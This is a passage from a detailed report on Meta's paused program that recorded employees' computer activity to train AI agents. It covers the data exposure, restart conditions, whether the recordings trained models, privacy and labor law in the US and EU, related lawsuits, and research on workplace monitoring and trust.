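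No published statement by Zuckerberg supports the headlines that credited him with the pause. Clayton spoke for the company, Kasriel explained the pause to employees, and Bosworth answered their complaints. The BBC's *Meta halts worker tracking for AI training due to privacy fears* carries a photograph of Zuckerberg but doesn't quote him, and Rollet and Dixit, who broke the story, don't say who gave the order.

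Zuckerberg's memo of 12 June predated the pause. At the town hall on 2 July, he said that the reorganization had not been as "clean" as it could have been and that executives had misjudged its timing. Bosworth, rather than Zuckerberg, discussed the tracking, according to a Reuters story published by Aaj TV as *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026).

Zuckerberg very probably knew about the pause and could have prevented it. He had defended MCI in person in April, and a chief executive would normally hear that such a contentious program was about to stop. But this is an inference from his position, and the evidence shows only that Meta paused the program. He may have ordered the pause himself or approved a decision that Kasriel or Bosworth had already made.

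### The security failure and the protest

Meta said it paused the program because the data had been exposed. Engadget's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* accepts this and explicitly rules out employees' displeasure and possible violations of privacy law as reasons. The BBC also reports the exposure as the immediate cause, but says the pause followed "weeks of blow-back".

The order of events mostly supports Meta's explanation. By 22 June, the petition had been circulating for more than six weeks and had led only to a pause button and some exemptions. Meta then stopped the whole program four days after discovering that the data was exposed.

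Meta knew on Thursday that people across the company could read private conversations, but it kept recording for four more days, until Monday. According to Kasriel, Meta thought it had fixed the problem within four hours, which is a sensible reason for continuing. Learning that the fix had failed was arguably worse than discovering the exposure, because it meant the engineers didn't fully understand where the data was or who could open it.

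But by Monday, the security notice was also circulating, employees were filling internal forums with complaints, and two news outlets had documents. Meta had already been embarrassed in May, when a flaw in its AI chatbot allowed people to hijack several Instagram accounts, as Rollet and Dixit note. Any of this could have persuaded an executive to pause the program.

Meta also didn't strictly have to stop recording to close the leak. The exposed tables contained data it already had, and it could have restricted access to them while the software kept running. If the engineers feared that new recordings would end up in the same unprotected places, that would be reason enough to stop. Still, the managers of a popular program might have accepted that risk for a few days, and MCI's managers had much less room to do so. *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* (Ticong,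 2026) reports that a former employee who had taken part in the protest called the lapse "a mess" and said workers had warned the leadership about the risks to employee and customer data.

The pause may also have done Meta little harm. Ramirez reports that Kasriel told employees Meta had already gathered enough information to evaluate the program's long-term value. Ramirez paraphrases this claim and doesn't say where it comes from, so it is weaker evidence than Kasriel's quoted remarks, but it is plausible. If 10,000 employees had each produced one usable task a day for 40 working days, Meta would have had 400,000 recordings, nearly 18 times as many as the whole AgentNet dataset. Wang and colleagues measured clear improvements with far fewer. Zuckerberg had described MCI in April as a hypothesis, and a company can pause data collection once it has enough to test one.

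Bosworth announced at the town hall that any new version of MCI would be opt-in. The protest explains this change much better than the leak does. Making the program voluntary would have reduced the number of people affected by the exposure but would not have prevented it, because volunteers' messages would have been just as readable in an open table.

It does address the petition's main complaint, which was about consent. One employee told the BBC that many technical workers were open to helping Meta catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that people were angry because the tracking "was forced on us, there was no consent". If that view is typical, many technical workers might volunteer.

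Meta also made other concessions that summer. Reuters described Zuckerberg and other executives as trying to moderate some of the year's changes "without fundamentally changing course". Paul and Babu reported that Zuckerberg, in his June memo, promised larger budgets for team offsites and a company hackathon in July. An opt-in MCI fits that pattern, since Meta would keep the project but remove the part employees resented most.

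The exposure probably led Meta to stop recording, and the protest probably determined the terms on which Meta could resume. It is harder to say whether the same leak would have led Meta to pause a program that employees had not objected to.

### The conditions for a restart

Kasriel told employees on 22 June that Meta would turn MCI back on only "when we are confident in the effectiveness of our data protection controls". Landymore, in *Meta’s Program That Spies on Every Employee’s Computer Just Blew Up*, takes this to mean that Meta was "poised to resume" the tracking once it had settled the issue. That is stronger than Kasriel's statement, which set a condition but did not promise that Meta would meet it. Ticong notes that Meta gave no timeline.

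The condition is also hard to check, because Kasriel didn't say which controls he meant, how Meta would test them or whether anyone outside the project would have to agree. In his memo of 2 June, he had also said he was confident in the protections in place at launch, 16 days before Meta discovered that they had failed.

The new wording is a slight improvement, because "effectiveness" refers to how the controls work in practice. Meta could have made the condition much more convincing by adding a test, such as a month of daily checks that found no exposed MCI data.

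On 2 July, Bosworth said that if Meta turned the program back on, it would do so only after completing its review of the incident, and only for people who chose to take part.

A voluntary program would still capture messages from colleagues who had not volunteered. Meta could exclude chat and email, or let volunteers check each recording before submitting it, but Bosworth's reported remarks don't cover this.

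Business Standard, in an article dated 15 September, cites a Business Insider report that MCI was still suspended two months after the halt. Two months after 22 June is late August, so the information may have been a few weeks old when the article appeared. Meta described the program as suspended, not cancelled.

Between then and early December 2026, there were no known reports of a restart, a cancellation or published findings from the investigation. The lack of reports is only moderate evidence that the program is still off. If Meta had begun recording thousands of employees again without their consent, reporters would very likely have found out within days, as they did in April. But a trial with, say, 50 willing engineers could easily have gone unreported.

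### Whether the recordings trained a model

Bosworth also told the town hall that, according to the review, no employee data had gone into AI training. This can't be true of all employee data, because Meta had assigned thousands of employees to write training problems by hand, so he evidently meant only the recordings. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg says Meta's AI agent progress is slower than expected* reports the narrower finding that Meta had used no data from the tracking tool to train its models.

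Even the narrower claim leaves some room for doubt. According to Reuters, the review was of the security incident, so it may have covered only the exposed tables and not everything MCI had collected. Bosworth also spoke of the review as unfinished, so its finding on this point could have changed, although investigators can usually establish fairly quickly which datasets went into a training run.

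Whether Bosworth's statement is accurate also depends on what counts as training. Kasriel reportedly said Meta had enough data to evaluate the program. The most direct evaluation would be to train a small experimental model on some of the recordings and see whether it used a computer better. If Meta had done that before July, Bosworth's statement would be true only of the models it releases to the public. Meta may also have had enough data for such an experiment but not yet run it. The researcher who put the data in the wrong place was working with a processed version of it, so somebody was at least preparing it for use.

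Business Standard reported in September that Meta had not explained whether it used the data to train models, which seems to contradict Bosworth. He was speaking to employees at an internal meeting, and his remarks became public through a recording that Reuters heard, which probably explains the discrepancy. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment that day. Meta told its staff that it had not trained on the data as of early July, but it apparently never gave the public an official answer.

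His statement is probably true of Meta's main models, given how briefly MCI had run. He had a reason to say it, because anxious employees wanted to hear it, but it was also mildly embarrassing to admit that two months of unpopular recording had not yet improved any product.

### Pausing, deleting and unlearning

A pause stops new recordings but doesn't affect those a company already has, and deleting those doesn't change a model already trained on them. The table shows what each step would achieve for the recording of the taxi claim if Meta had also trained a model on it.

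| Step | What it achieves | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the collection | The software records no new conversations | The image showing the diagnosis, every copy of it, and the model |
| Delete the original recording | The image is gone from its original table | Text that researchers extracted from the image, other copies, and the model |
| Delete all copies and backups | No stored record of the diagnosis remains | The model, which might still reproduce it |
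| Retrain the model without the recording | The model no longer depends on the recording | Whatever people remember reading |

Deleting every copy is difficult. Meta's first attempt even to restrict access to the data failed, and Meta would have to delete the data from all the same places, along with anything researchers had made from the recordings. An AI-written commentary like OpenCUA's might well mention what was in the chat window.

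Removing the influence of data from a trained model is harder still. Training has already adjusted the model's parameters, and deleting the recordings doesn't change them. The reliable remedy is to retrain on the remaining recordings, starting from a saved version of the model that was never trained on the deleted ones. This is affordable if the deleted recordings were added near the end of training, but very expensive if they were used from the start.

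Researchers have also developed methods, known as machine unlearning, that need less computing power and adjust a finished model to make it less likely to reproduce particular material. It is hard to verify that these methods work, because a model that no longer repeats a sentence when asked directly may still reveal it when the question is worded differently.

If Bosworth was right that no model had been trained on the recordings, Meta needed none of this in July, because deleting every copy would have been enough. Deletion would no longer be enough once somebody used the stored data in a training run.

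Meta mentioned only one of these steps, the pause, in its reported statements from June to September. It had a legitimate reason not to delete everything immediately, because investigators would need the exposed tables and the logs of who had queried them to find out whether anyone had read their colleagues' messages. That reason weakens as months pass, and investigators could keep the logs without keeping the conversations.

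Meta says it cannot delete one person's records, but it could still delete all of them. The limitation matters if Meta brings the program back for volunteers only, because the recordings from April to June come from people who were not allowed to refuse. Someone who declined to join the new program could not have their earlier recordings removed unless Meta deleted the whole collection.

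## What privacy and labor law says about the program

An employee who wants Meta to erase a recording has different rights in Texas, California and Ireland. US federal law mostly lets employers record work computers if they tell people first, and a few states specify how they must do so. California adds rights to see and delete personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, and it may protect an employee in Dublin whose message appears on a screen in California. As of early December 2026, no court or regulator was known to have ruled on whether MCI was lawful.

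### Federal wiretap law

The main federal statute, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* in the U.S. Code (2023), makes it a crime to intentionally intercept an electronic communication such as an email or a chat message. Two exceptions matter to employers. A company may intercept a message if one party consented beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as an invasion of privacy). A company that provides the email or chat service may also intercept messages when necessary to run the service or protect the company's rights or property.

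The service exception suits software that looks for confidential documents leaving the company, but it suits MCI poorly because Meta can run its email system without training a model on the emails. If Meta attached MCI to its data security software, as one employee concluded from the log files, the exception would not automatically cover both uses.

Meta would therefore rely mainly on consent. Its US employees had to accept a consent request, and the statute doesn't expressly require a real choice. Courts have often inferred consent when an employer announced monitoring and employees kept using its systems. The petition's complaint about "nonconsensually extracting" data is much stronger as a moral argument than as a federal wiretap claim. Because one party's consent is enough, an American employee's acceptance would also cover messages she receives from Dublin.

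Meta might not need an exception. In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the federal appeals court for California held that interception means acquiring a message during transmission, not from storage. A snapshot of a chat that has already arrived may fall outside that definition. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal judge in Los Angeles dismissed a wiretap charge over a device that logged keystrokes, because he concluded that the statute did not cover signals between a keyboard and its computer. Other courts have read the law more broadly, but these decisions favor Meta in California, where most of its engineers work.

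Penalties for breaking this law include up to five years in prison, fines of up to $500,000 for organizations, and damages, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview *Privacy*.

California's wiretap law is stricter and generally requires the consent of everyone involved before someone records a confidential communication or reads a message in transit. It allows damages of $5,000 per violation. Meta notified its employees abroad that it might capture their messages, but a doctor or accountant who writes to an employee's Gmail account would not have been notified. Outsiders like these probably have the best wiretap argument against MCI. They would still have to show that the software read the message in transit, or that they could reasonably expect nobody to record an email.

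### States that require notice

Three states had laws in force during the two months of recording that specifically require private employers to give notice of electronic monitoring.

| State | Required notice | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Written notice on hiring, which the employee must acknowledge, and a posted notice | $500 for a first offense, $1,000 for a second, $3,000 for each later one |
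| Connecticut | Written notice of the types of monitoring, which the employer can give by posting it | The same as in New York |
| Delaware | A notice on each day the employee uses company email or internet access, or a single notice that the employee acknowledges | $100 per violation |

None of these laws lets an employee refuse. *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring*, a section of the New York Civil Rights Law, requires employers to warn that any email or internet use may be monitored "at any and all times". A general form signed on an engineer's first day would probably satisfy that rule, even if it didn't mention AI. The Delaware Code's *Employment Practices* also requires notice of monitoring "activity or policies" but doesn't require employers to explain how they will use the data.

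The Connecticut Department of Labor's sample notice is even less informative. It is a checklist with "Computer" as one item, alongside telephone, camera and radio. An employer could check that box without telling employees that it was saving their keystrokes.

The state has since tightened its law. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees* (2026) has required employers to disclose the specific locations of monitoring since 1 October, more than three months after Meta paused MCI. The governor signed the act on 4 June, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026). The law firm Wiggin and Dana writes in *New Connecticut Law Targets Employee Monitoring and Surveillance Practices* that the act probably covers automated tools that track productivity. But the law's definition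 of monitoring still applies only to information collected "on an employer's premises", so an engineer working from home in Hartford might not be protected.

Maine's law goes further. Employers must tell employees before surveillance begins and give them written notice every year, and employees can refuse to install tracking apps on their own devices, according to a summary by the Maine Legislature. The law took effect on 29 July, according to Bernstein Shur's *Maine Enacts Law to Protect Workers from Employer Surveillance*, too late for the original program. The right to refuse would have helped little, since MCI ran on company laptops.

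Meta probably complied with most of these rules by announcing the program and asking employees to accept it. Even if it didn't, the penalties are too small to influence Meta, which takes in more than $3,000 a second.

### California's privacy law

The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employees since January 2023. A large employer must tell them which categories of personal information it collects, why, and how long it keeps them. Employees can ask for a copy of their data, ask the company to correct or delete it, and stop the company from selling it. The company may not retaliate against them for using these rights.

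The petition's signers most wanted a general right to refuse collection, but the act does not give employees one. It does require that collection be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Meta could argue that it needs to record real work to get realistic training data. Critics could reply that recording volunteers, or leaving chat windows out of the images, would have served the same purpose with less private material.

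The act also treats health information as sensitive, along with the contents of emails and texts unless the business is their intended recipient. Meta may be the intended recipient of a message about a product launch, but almost certainly not of one from an employee's doctor. Since January 2026, state regulations have required businesses to assess the risks before starting most new uses of sensitive information. The exceptions for employee data cover uses such as payroll and benefits, not AI training. Because Meta hasn't published its privacy review of MCI, outsiders can't tell whether it assessed the risks as required.

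The right to deletion is the hardest to apply, because Meta told staff that it couldn't find an individual's records. California doesn't generally require a business to re-identify data that it doesn't keep in an identifiable form. But data counts as "deidentified" only if nobody can reasonably link it to a person and the business publicly commits not to try. A screenshot showing an employee's name would fail the first condition. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce most of the act, so an employee whose request Meta refused could complain to them but usually couldn't sue.

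### Protection for joint protest

The flyers and the petition cited a federal law, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, according to *Meta faces pushback over tracking employee clicks and keystrokes for AI training* (2026), a Reuters story published by News Times. Section 7 of the act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. An employer may not fire, discipline or threaten them for it. Signing a petition about workplace surveillance and urging colleagues to sign it are fairly clear examples of protected activity.

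The protection excludes supervisors, so the engineering manager who asked Bosworth how to opt out may not have been covered. Employers can usually ban leaflets in working areas, so Meta had a better case for removing flyers from meeting rooms than from bathrooms. But it could not lawfully remove protest flyers while leaving other notices up.

The act protects employees who protest, but it doesn't require a company without a union to grant what their petition demands. If Meta's US employees had a union, the company would probably have had to bargain with it before introducing MCI. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, held in 1997 that Colgate-Palmolive had to bargain over hidden cameras.

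MCI also raised a labor-law problem because employees discussed their protest on the computers it was recording. Recording everyone for another purpose is not necessarily illegal spying on organizers, but a manager's search of the recordings for organizers' names would be much harder to defend legally.

HRD's *Meta workers are posting flyers in bathroom stalls* claims that the board has been explicit that using AI to interfere with organizing is illegal. Such interference is illegal with or without AI, but the rules on surveillance are less firm than the article suggests. The best-known federal attempt to tighten them was a 2022 memo by the board's general counsel, not a board ruling, and her successor withdrew it in February 2025.

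### Whether the exposure was a notifiable breach

Letting colleagues open data they should not see can be a breach, but US law usually requires notice only if someone acquires the data. California requires notice when someone acquires certain unencrypted personal information without authorization. The information must include a name together with something like a Social Security number or medical details, so most chat messages would not qualify. An employee who acquires the data in good faith for the company's purposes does not cause a breach, provided the data is not disclosed further.

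New York's rule is broader because unauthorized access triggers it even if nobody copies the data. It has a similar exception for employees acting in good faith. Both rules could apply if an engineer read a colleague's medical details out of curiosity, but normally not if a table was open to everyone and nobody opened it. Whether Meta had to notify anyone therefore depends on the query logs. If Meta was right that it had no indication of improper access, it probably had no such duty in these states.

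The GDPR defines a breach more widely, as a security failure that leads to unauthorized disclosure of or access to personal data, even by accident. This includes access by colleagues who lack permission. A company must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If the exposed tables contained messages from Dublin and the GDPR applied, the deadline for reporting the discovery on 18 June would have been 21 June, the day before Meta paused MCI. Meta has not disclosed whether the tables contained European data or whether it notified a regulator.

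### The Federal Trade Commission order

Meta is also under a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The company, then called Facebook, agreed to the order and a $5 billion penalty in 2019, and the version in force runs until 2040. Meta must maintain a privacy program, review new products and practices for privacy risks, and submit to outside assessments.

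One clause of the order addresses a problem very similar to what went wrong in June. It requires Meta to let only employees with a business need open the tables in its data warehouse that it knows contain "covered information". The order defines covered information as information from or about "an individual consumer".

The FTC's Meta order doesn't seem to reach most MCI data, because much of the order concerns Facebook's users, and an employee talking to a colleague at work is not a consumer in the ordinary sense. The FTC has sometimes interpreted its consumer protection role more broadly, as in its 2009 case against the pharmacy chain CVS Caremark, which concerned employees' records as well as customers'. But extending the Meta order to workplace chats would be hard to justify.

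The order more plausibly covers users' data that appeared on employees' screens. An engineer investigating a complaint might open a user's account, and MCI could save an image of it. If that image or its text ended up in one of the 45,000 tables, Meta might have broken the access rule, even if the order doesn't cover employees' own data. No published evidence shows this happened, and no FTC investigation of MCI was known by early December.

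### A chat from Dublin under the GDPR

In the earlier taxi claim example, an employee in Dublin mentions his cancer diagnosis in a chat with a colleague in California, and MCI saves an image of the chat. Meta's FAQ for staff confirmed that MCI could do this. Suppose the employee works for Meta's Irish company.

The GDPR covers processing "in the context of the activities" of a company's EU establishment, even if the computers are elsewhere. The Irish company employs the sender and provides the chat system he uses, so the regulation clearly covers his message when he sends it. Meta could argue that the recording is a separate activity, which an American company carries out on an American employee's laptop. But European courts have read "in the context of" broadly, and the Irish company may share responsibility if it sent messages to California knowing that MCI would record them.

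The GDPR can also apply to a company outside the EU that monitors people's behavior inside it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its guidelines that monitoring implies a specific purpose for collecting and reusing data about a person's behavior. Meta wanted to learn how the Californian uses her computer, so the man in Dublin might not count as monitored, which makes this argument weaker than the one based on the Irish company.

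Assuming the GDPR applies, Meta needs a legal basis for using the message. It can't rely on consent, since the sender gave none and his colleague can't give it for him. It can't rely on his employment contract either, because the contract doesn't require Meta to train a model on his chats. That leaves "legitimate interests", which allows processing that is necessary for a reasonable aim unless the person's interests outweigh that aim. The Board accepted in 2024 that training an AI model can be a legitimate aim. But Meta would have to show that it needed this man's message, even though it mainly wanted to record his colleague filling in a form.

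Purpose limitation bars a company from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Regulators consider the link between the two purposes, what the person could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences and any safeguards. The sender wrote to confide in a coworker, which has very little to do with training a computer-use agent. Meta could point to its notice to employees abroad and its plan to mask screen content during training. Those safeguards help, but although Meta notified him that it would capture his messages, he could prevent this only by not writing to American colleagues.

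His diagnosis makes Meta's position much worse. The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023, in another case involving Meta, that the prohibition covers a whole set of data collected together if it contains even one sensitive item that the company can't separate out at the time. A screenshot fits that description well, which would weaken any argument by Meta that it had no interest in his health. A German appeals court in Cologne took a more lenient view in 2025, when it allowed Meta to train AI on users' public posts, but this man's message was private.

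### Testing the claim about "dissociated" data

The sender might also ask Meta to delete the image. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure in several situations, including when a company processed their data unlawfully or when they object and the company has no overriding reason to keep it. Meta had told staff that it couldn't delete an individual's data because the data would be "dissociated" from people's identities.

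That answer doesn't settle whether the sender can be identified, though it may well describe how Meta stores the data. The GDPR counts data as personal if someone can identify the person it relates to by means reasonably likely to be used, including combining it with other records. The image shows the sender's name at the top of the chat. Meta may also be able to retrieve the original conversation from its chat system, with the time and exact wording.

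Suppose Meta had recorded 10,000 employees for 40 working days, taking one image a minute for eight hours a day. It would have 192 million images. If 100 computers could each extract the text from ten images a second, they would finish in a little over two days. Meta could then search the text for an employee's name or for a sentence the employee remembers writing. These numbers are invented, but a company that builds large AI models could handle a job of this size.

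A search would not find everything and could miss, for example, an image that shows half a sentence and no name. Under the GDPR, a company that can't identify someone in its data doesn't have to collect more information just to answer that person's request. But if the person supplies details that make identification possible, such as the time of the chat, their rights apply again. The June exposure also weakens Meta's position, because the affected tables contained private conversations, some of them presumably as searchable text.

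Meta's claim is therefore plausible for a series of anonymous clicks but weak for a chat that shows both participants' names. Pausing the program doesn't resolve the issue, since storing personal data also counts as processing under the GDPR.

### The Irish regulator, the advocates and Meta's reply

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, has said little publicly. A spokesperson said Meta had told the DPC that collecting screen content or EU employees' data was not part of the tool's "primary purpose", according to a Reuters story that Allwork.Space ran as *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026). The spokesperson neither endorsed nor rejected Meta's position.

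The word "primary" in that sentence might help Meta argue that it wasn't monitoring people in Europe. It would help much less with the rest of the GDPR, which has no general exemption for personal data that a company collects incidentally. The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) suggests that such exceptions exist in some contexts but doesn't identify one.

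Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at the Austrian privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that even limited or indirect capture of EU employees' data could violate the GDPR. She thought the dispute might depend on whether the capture was "incidental" and on purpose limitation. In her view, putting an employee's chat into an AI model is "incompatible with that initial purpose" of communicating at work. NOYB is an opponent of Meta and regularly brings complaints against it, but the text of the regulation supports Sardeli on purpose limitation.

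Johnny Ryan, who directs the Enforce unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, called it "essential" that the DPC investigate. He argued that the case concerned every employee whom AI could replace, not only those at Meta. This is a reasonable argument for giving the case priority, but the GDPR gives employees no right against being replaced by AI.

Meta's spokesman Dave Arnold replied that the company had "carefully considered and mitigated potential privacy risks" and was committed to complying with the law. He declined to answer detailed questions about the tool's legality or discuss Meta's exchanges with regulators. Meta has not publicly named the legal basis it would rely on for European messages. Bosworth later admitted that the program fell short of its own privacy review, which weakens Arnold's assurance because the GDPR requires companies to secure personal data in practice.

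The DPC had not opened a formal investigation by 1 June, according to The Next Web, and there was no public report of one by early December. It may have dealt with Meta informally, as it has before. In 2024 Meta paused plans to train AI on European users' public posts after the DPC raised problems with the plans, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025). Meta later revised the plans, and the DPC asked it for a report on how well its safeguards worked.

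Some EU countries add their own rules for employers. Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970 lets employers use equipment capable of remotely monitoring workers only for organizational or production needs, workplace safety or the protection of company property. The employer must first reach an agreement with union representatives or get permission from the labor inspectorate. Tools that employees need for their work are exempt, but software that records how they use those tools would be hard to fit into that exemption. Meta installed MCI only in the US, so these limits would matter most if it extended the program to staff in Italy.

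### The layoff lawsuit and the labor charge

Only one known lawsuit mentions MCI, and it is mainly about layoffs. In July 2026, 26 current and former employees sued Meta in federal court in California, alleging that AI systems had helped select them for dismissal and had penalized them for taking medical or family leave. They claim that one input to those systems was a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history, according to Euronext's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows if AI fires you*, which carries part of a Reuters analysis.

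If this is true, Meta broke its promise not to use MCI data to assess performance. HRD's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* reports that the complaint also alleges the software sometimes captured voice, video and location. That is far more than Meta described or the employee's log analysis showed. Meta denies the allegations and says people made the layoff decisions. The timing gives some reason to doubt the allegations, since the layoffs began only four weeks after Meta announced MCI. But the plaintiffs describe a monitoring program that Meta only later announced as MCI, so they may be alleging that the recording began earlier.

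They also claim that some teams saw no consent prompt, according to The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers*. If so, Meta would find it harder to rely on consent under the wiretap law, although employees who read the announcement and kept working might still have given implied consent.

Judge William Orrick refused to block the dismissals immediately. He found "serious questions going to the merits" but decided that later compensation could repair most of the harm, according to the law firm Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. He made a partial exception for four plaintiffs on Meta-sponsored visas, who might have to leave the country, and ordered the company to explain how and why it had selected them. He did not find that Meta had used MCI data in the layoffs.

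The plaintiffs' main difficulty is evidence because, in Orrick's words, "they were not in the rooms where it happened." Their employment agreements also require individual arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026) explains that they can't bring a class action and that arbitration is confidential, so evidence from one case may never reach other employees. Employees who sued over the recordings themselves would probably have to arbitrate too, but an accountant whose email MCI captured would not, because she never signed Meta's employment agreement.

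An individual filed a labor board charge against Meta on 30 July, and the case was still open in August. The NLRB's case page *Meta* (2026) lists an allegation of retaliation for concerted activity, the kind of joint action that Section 7 protects. The page doesn't describe the activity or mention MCI, so the charge could concern something else. The charge is only an accusation, and the board's staff must investigate it before deciding whether to bring a case.

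### Bills on workplace surveillance

*Meta hits pause on AI-powered employee tracking after internal data leak* (Stephens, 2026) reports that lawmakers were pushing for new limits on monitoring when Meta paused the program. By early December, Congress had not passed a general law on workplace surveillance. The best-known proposal, the Stop Spying Bosses Act, would have required employers to disclose what they collect and banned some uses, such as monitoring union activity. Senators introduced it in 2023, and it expired without a vote when that Congress ended in January 2025.

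California's legislature passed a related bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. It would have restricted the use of automated systems to discipline or fire people, so it was more relevant to the layoff lawsuit's allegations than to the recording of employees to train AI.

The new laws in Connecticut and Maine go further, but Meta could probably comply with both and still run MCI on company laptops. Fisher Phillips' *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance* notes that Maine limits some practices, while New York, Connecticut and Delaware mainly require notice. To meet the petition's demands, a law would have to restrict the use of employees' recordings for AI training, or at least let employees refuse without risking their jobs.

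## What studies find about monitoring and trust at work

US law mostly allowed Meta to record its employees without offering them a choice, but employees could still lose trust in the company. Psychologists and economists have studied how people react to electronic monitoring since the 1980s. They have measured stress, job satisfaction and performance much more often than trust, and they have usually studied workplaces where the employer wanted to check how well people worked. Meta said it wanted the recordings to train AI, so the findings apply only partly to MCI.

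### What researchers mean by trust

*How users make online privacy decisions in work and personal contexts* uses a common definition of trust as a state of mind that includes "the intention to accept vulnerability based upon positive expectations" of how someone else will behave. It names integrity, ability and benevolence as grounds for trusting someone. An employee who opens a letter from her doctor on a company laptop makes herself vulnerable to her employer. She may do it because she thinks the company keeps its promises, its engineers can protect her data, or its managers care what happens to her, and she can lose one of these beliefs while keeping the others.

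Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how strongly they agree with several statements and averaging the answers. *Reshaping relational social capital in the digital age* used five statements to measure whether employees felt that their supervisors trusted them, and another five to measure employees' own trust in colleagues, teams and the organization. Monitoring could affect both, because employees may take it as a sign that their employer distrusts them and trust the employer less in return.

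Trust also differs from stress and job satisfaction. A nurse on an understaffed ward can be exhausted and still trust the hospital, and an engineer can enjoy her work and salary without believing what the company tells her about privacy. A drop in satisfaction is therefore only indirect evidence of a drop in trust.

### What happens on average

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) averaged the results of many studies. They took account of the purpose of the monitoring, how invasive it was, whether it worked in real time and how openly employers explained it. The version they published in 2022 covered 94 groups of workers, about 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitoring raised stress whatever form it took, but workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them more openly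 and less invasively.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction*, combined 233 results from 70 groups of participants and reached similar conclusions. They reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that monitored people scored neither higher nor lower than others.

| Outcome | Groups | Participants | Correlation with monitoring | Chance that a monitored person scores higher than an unmonitored one |
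|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | 44% |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 56% |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | 49% |
| Rule-breaking | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 55% |

The last column puts each correlation in plainer terms, assuming that half the people are monitored and that scores follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress means that a monitored person picked at random would be more stressed than an unmonitored one about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 times if monitoring and stress were unrelated.

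This difference is small for any one person but could matter in a large company. Suppose half of 10,000 unmonitored employees have stress above a certain level. If monitoring causes the difference, recording all 10,000 would push nearly 900 more above that level.

Results vary widely around the averages. The spread estimated by Siegel and colleagues suggests that the correlation between monitoring and stress would lie between about −0.1 and 0.3 in roughly two thirds of settings. So monitoring is associated with considerably more stress in some workplaces, but with no difference or slightly less stress in others.

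The correlation between monitoring and stress also varied by setting, from 0.16 in real workplaces to zero in laboratories. This is not very surprising, since in one laboratory study the participants were undergraduates who put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes and had no job to lose. But the workplace studies are weaker evidence of cause and effect. Many took place in call centers, which monitor people closely and may be stressful for other reasons. Half of all the studies also date from 2009 or earlier, well before an employer could have used recordings to train a computer-use agent.

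The result on performance is the most awkward one for most employers, because improving performance is a common reason for monitoring people. It is much less awkward for Meta, which never claimed that MCI would make its engineers work harder.

### Targets and feedback

Siegel and colleagues found larger effects when employers combined monitoring with performance targets or feedback.

| Type of monitoring | Correlation with job satisfaction | Correlation with stress |
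|---|---|---|
| With feedback | −0.31 | 0.27 |
| Without feedback | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| With performance targets | −0.25 | 0.04 |
| Without performance targets | −0.08 | −0.01 |

A correlation of −0.31 means that a monitored person is less satisfied than an unmonitored one about 68 times in 100. Neither of the correlations without feedback was clearly different from zero.

According to Meta, MCI set no targets and gave employees no feedback. If employees believed this, the meta-analysis suggests a fairly mild effect on their stress and satisfaction, or perhaps none. This is the best argument for Meta's side in the monitoring research, but it has two weaknesses. The figures with and without feedback come from different studies, which may differ in other ways. Employees also had to take Meta's word that the recordings would not affect their appraisals, and the company was choosing whom to lay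 off in the same weeks.

### Monitoring and rule-breaking

Employers often monitor people to stop them from breaking rules. But in the two studies described in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) found that monitored employees were more likely to break them. They acknowledge that monitoring sometimes works and has reduced theft by restaurant workers.

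Researchers first surveyed more than 100 US employees. Those whose employers monitored them were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. The survey can't show whether the monitoring or the misconduct came first, since a company with a theft problem has more reason to install cameras.

Thiel and colleagues then ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half of them that they would work under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a series of tasks and, later, a chance to cheat. The people who expected surveillance cheated more. They were also more likely to hold the person in charge of the surveillance responsible for their behavior, which the researchers believe explains the difference.

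Fair treatment reduced the effect. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator treated participants and whether participants got the cash reward they were promised. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat.

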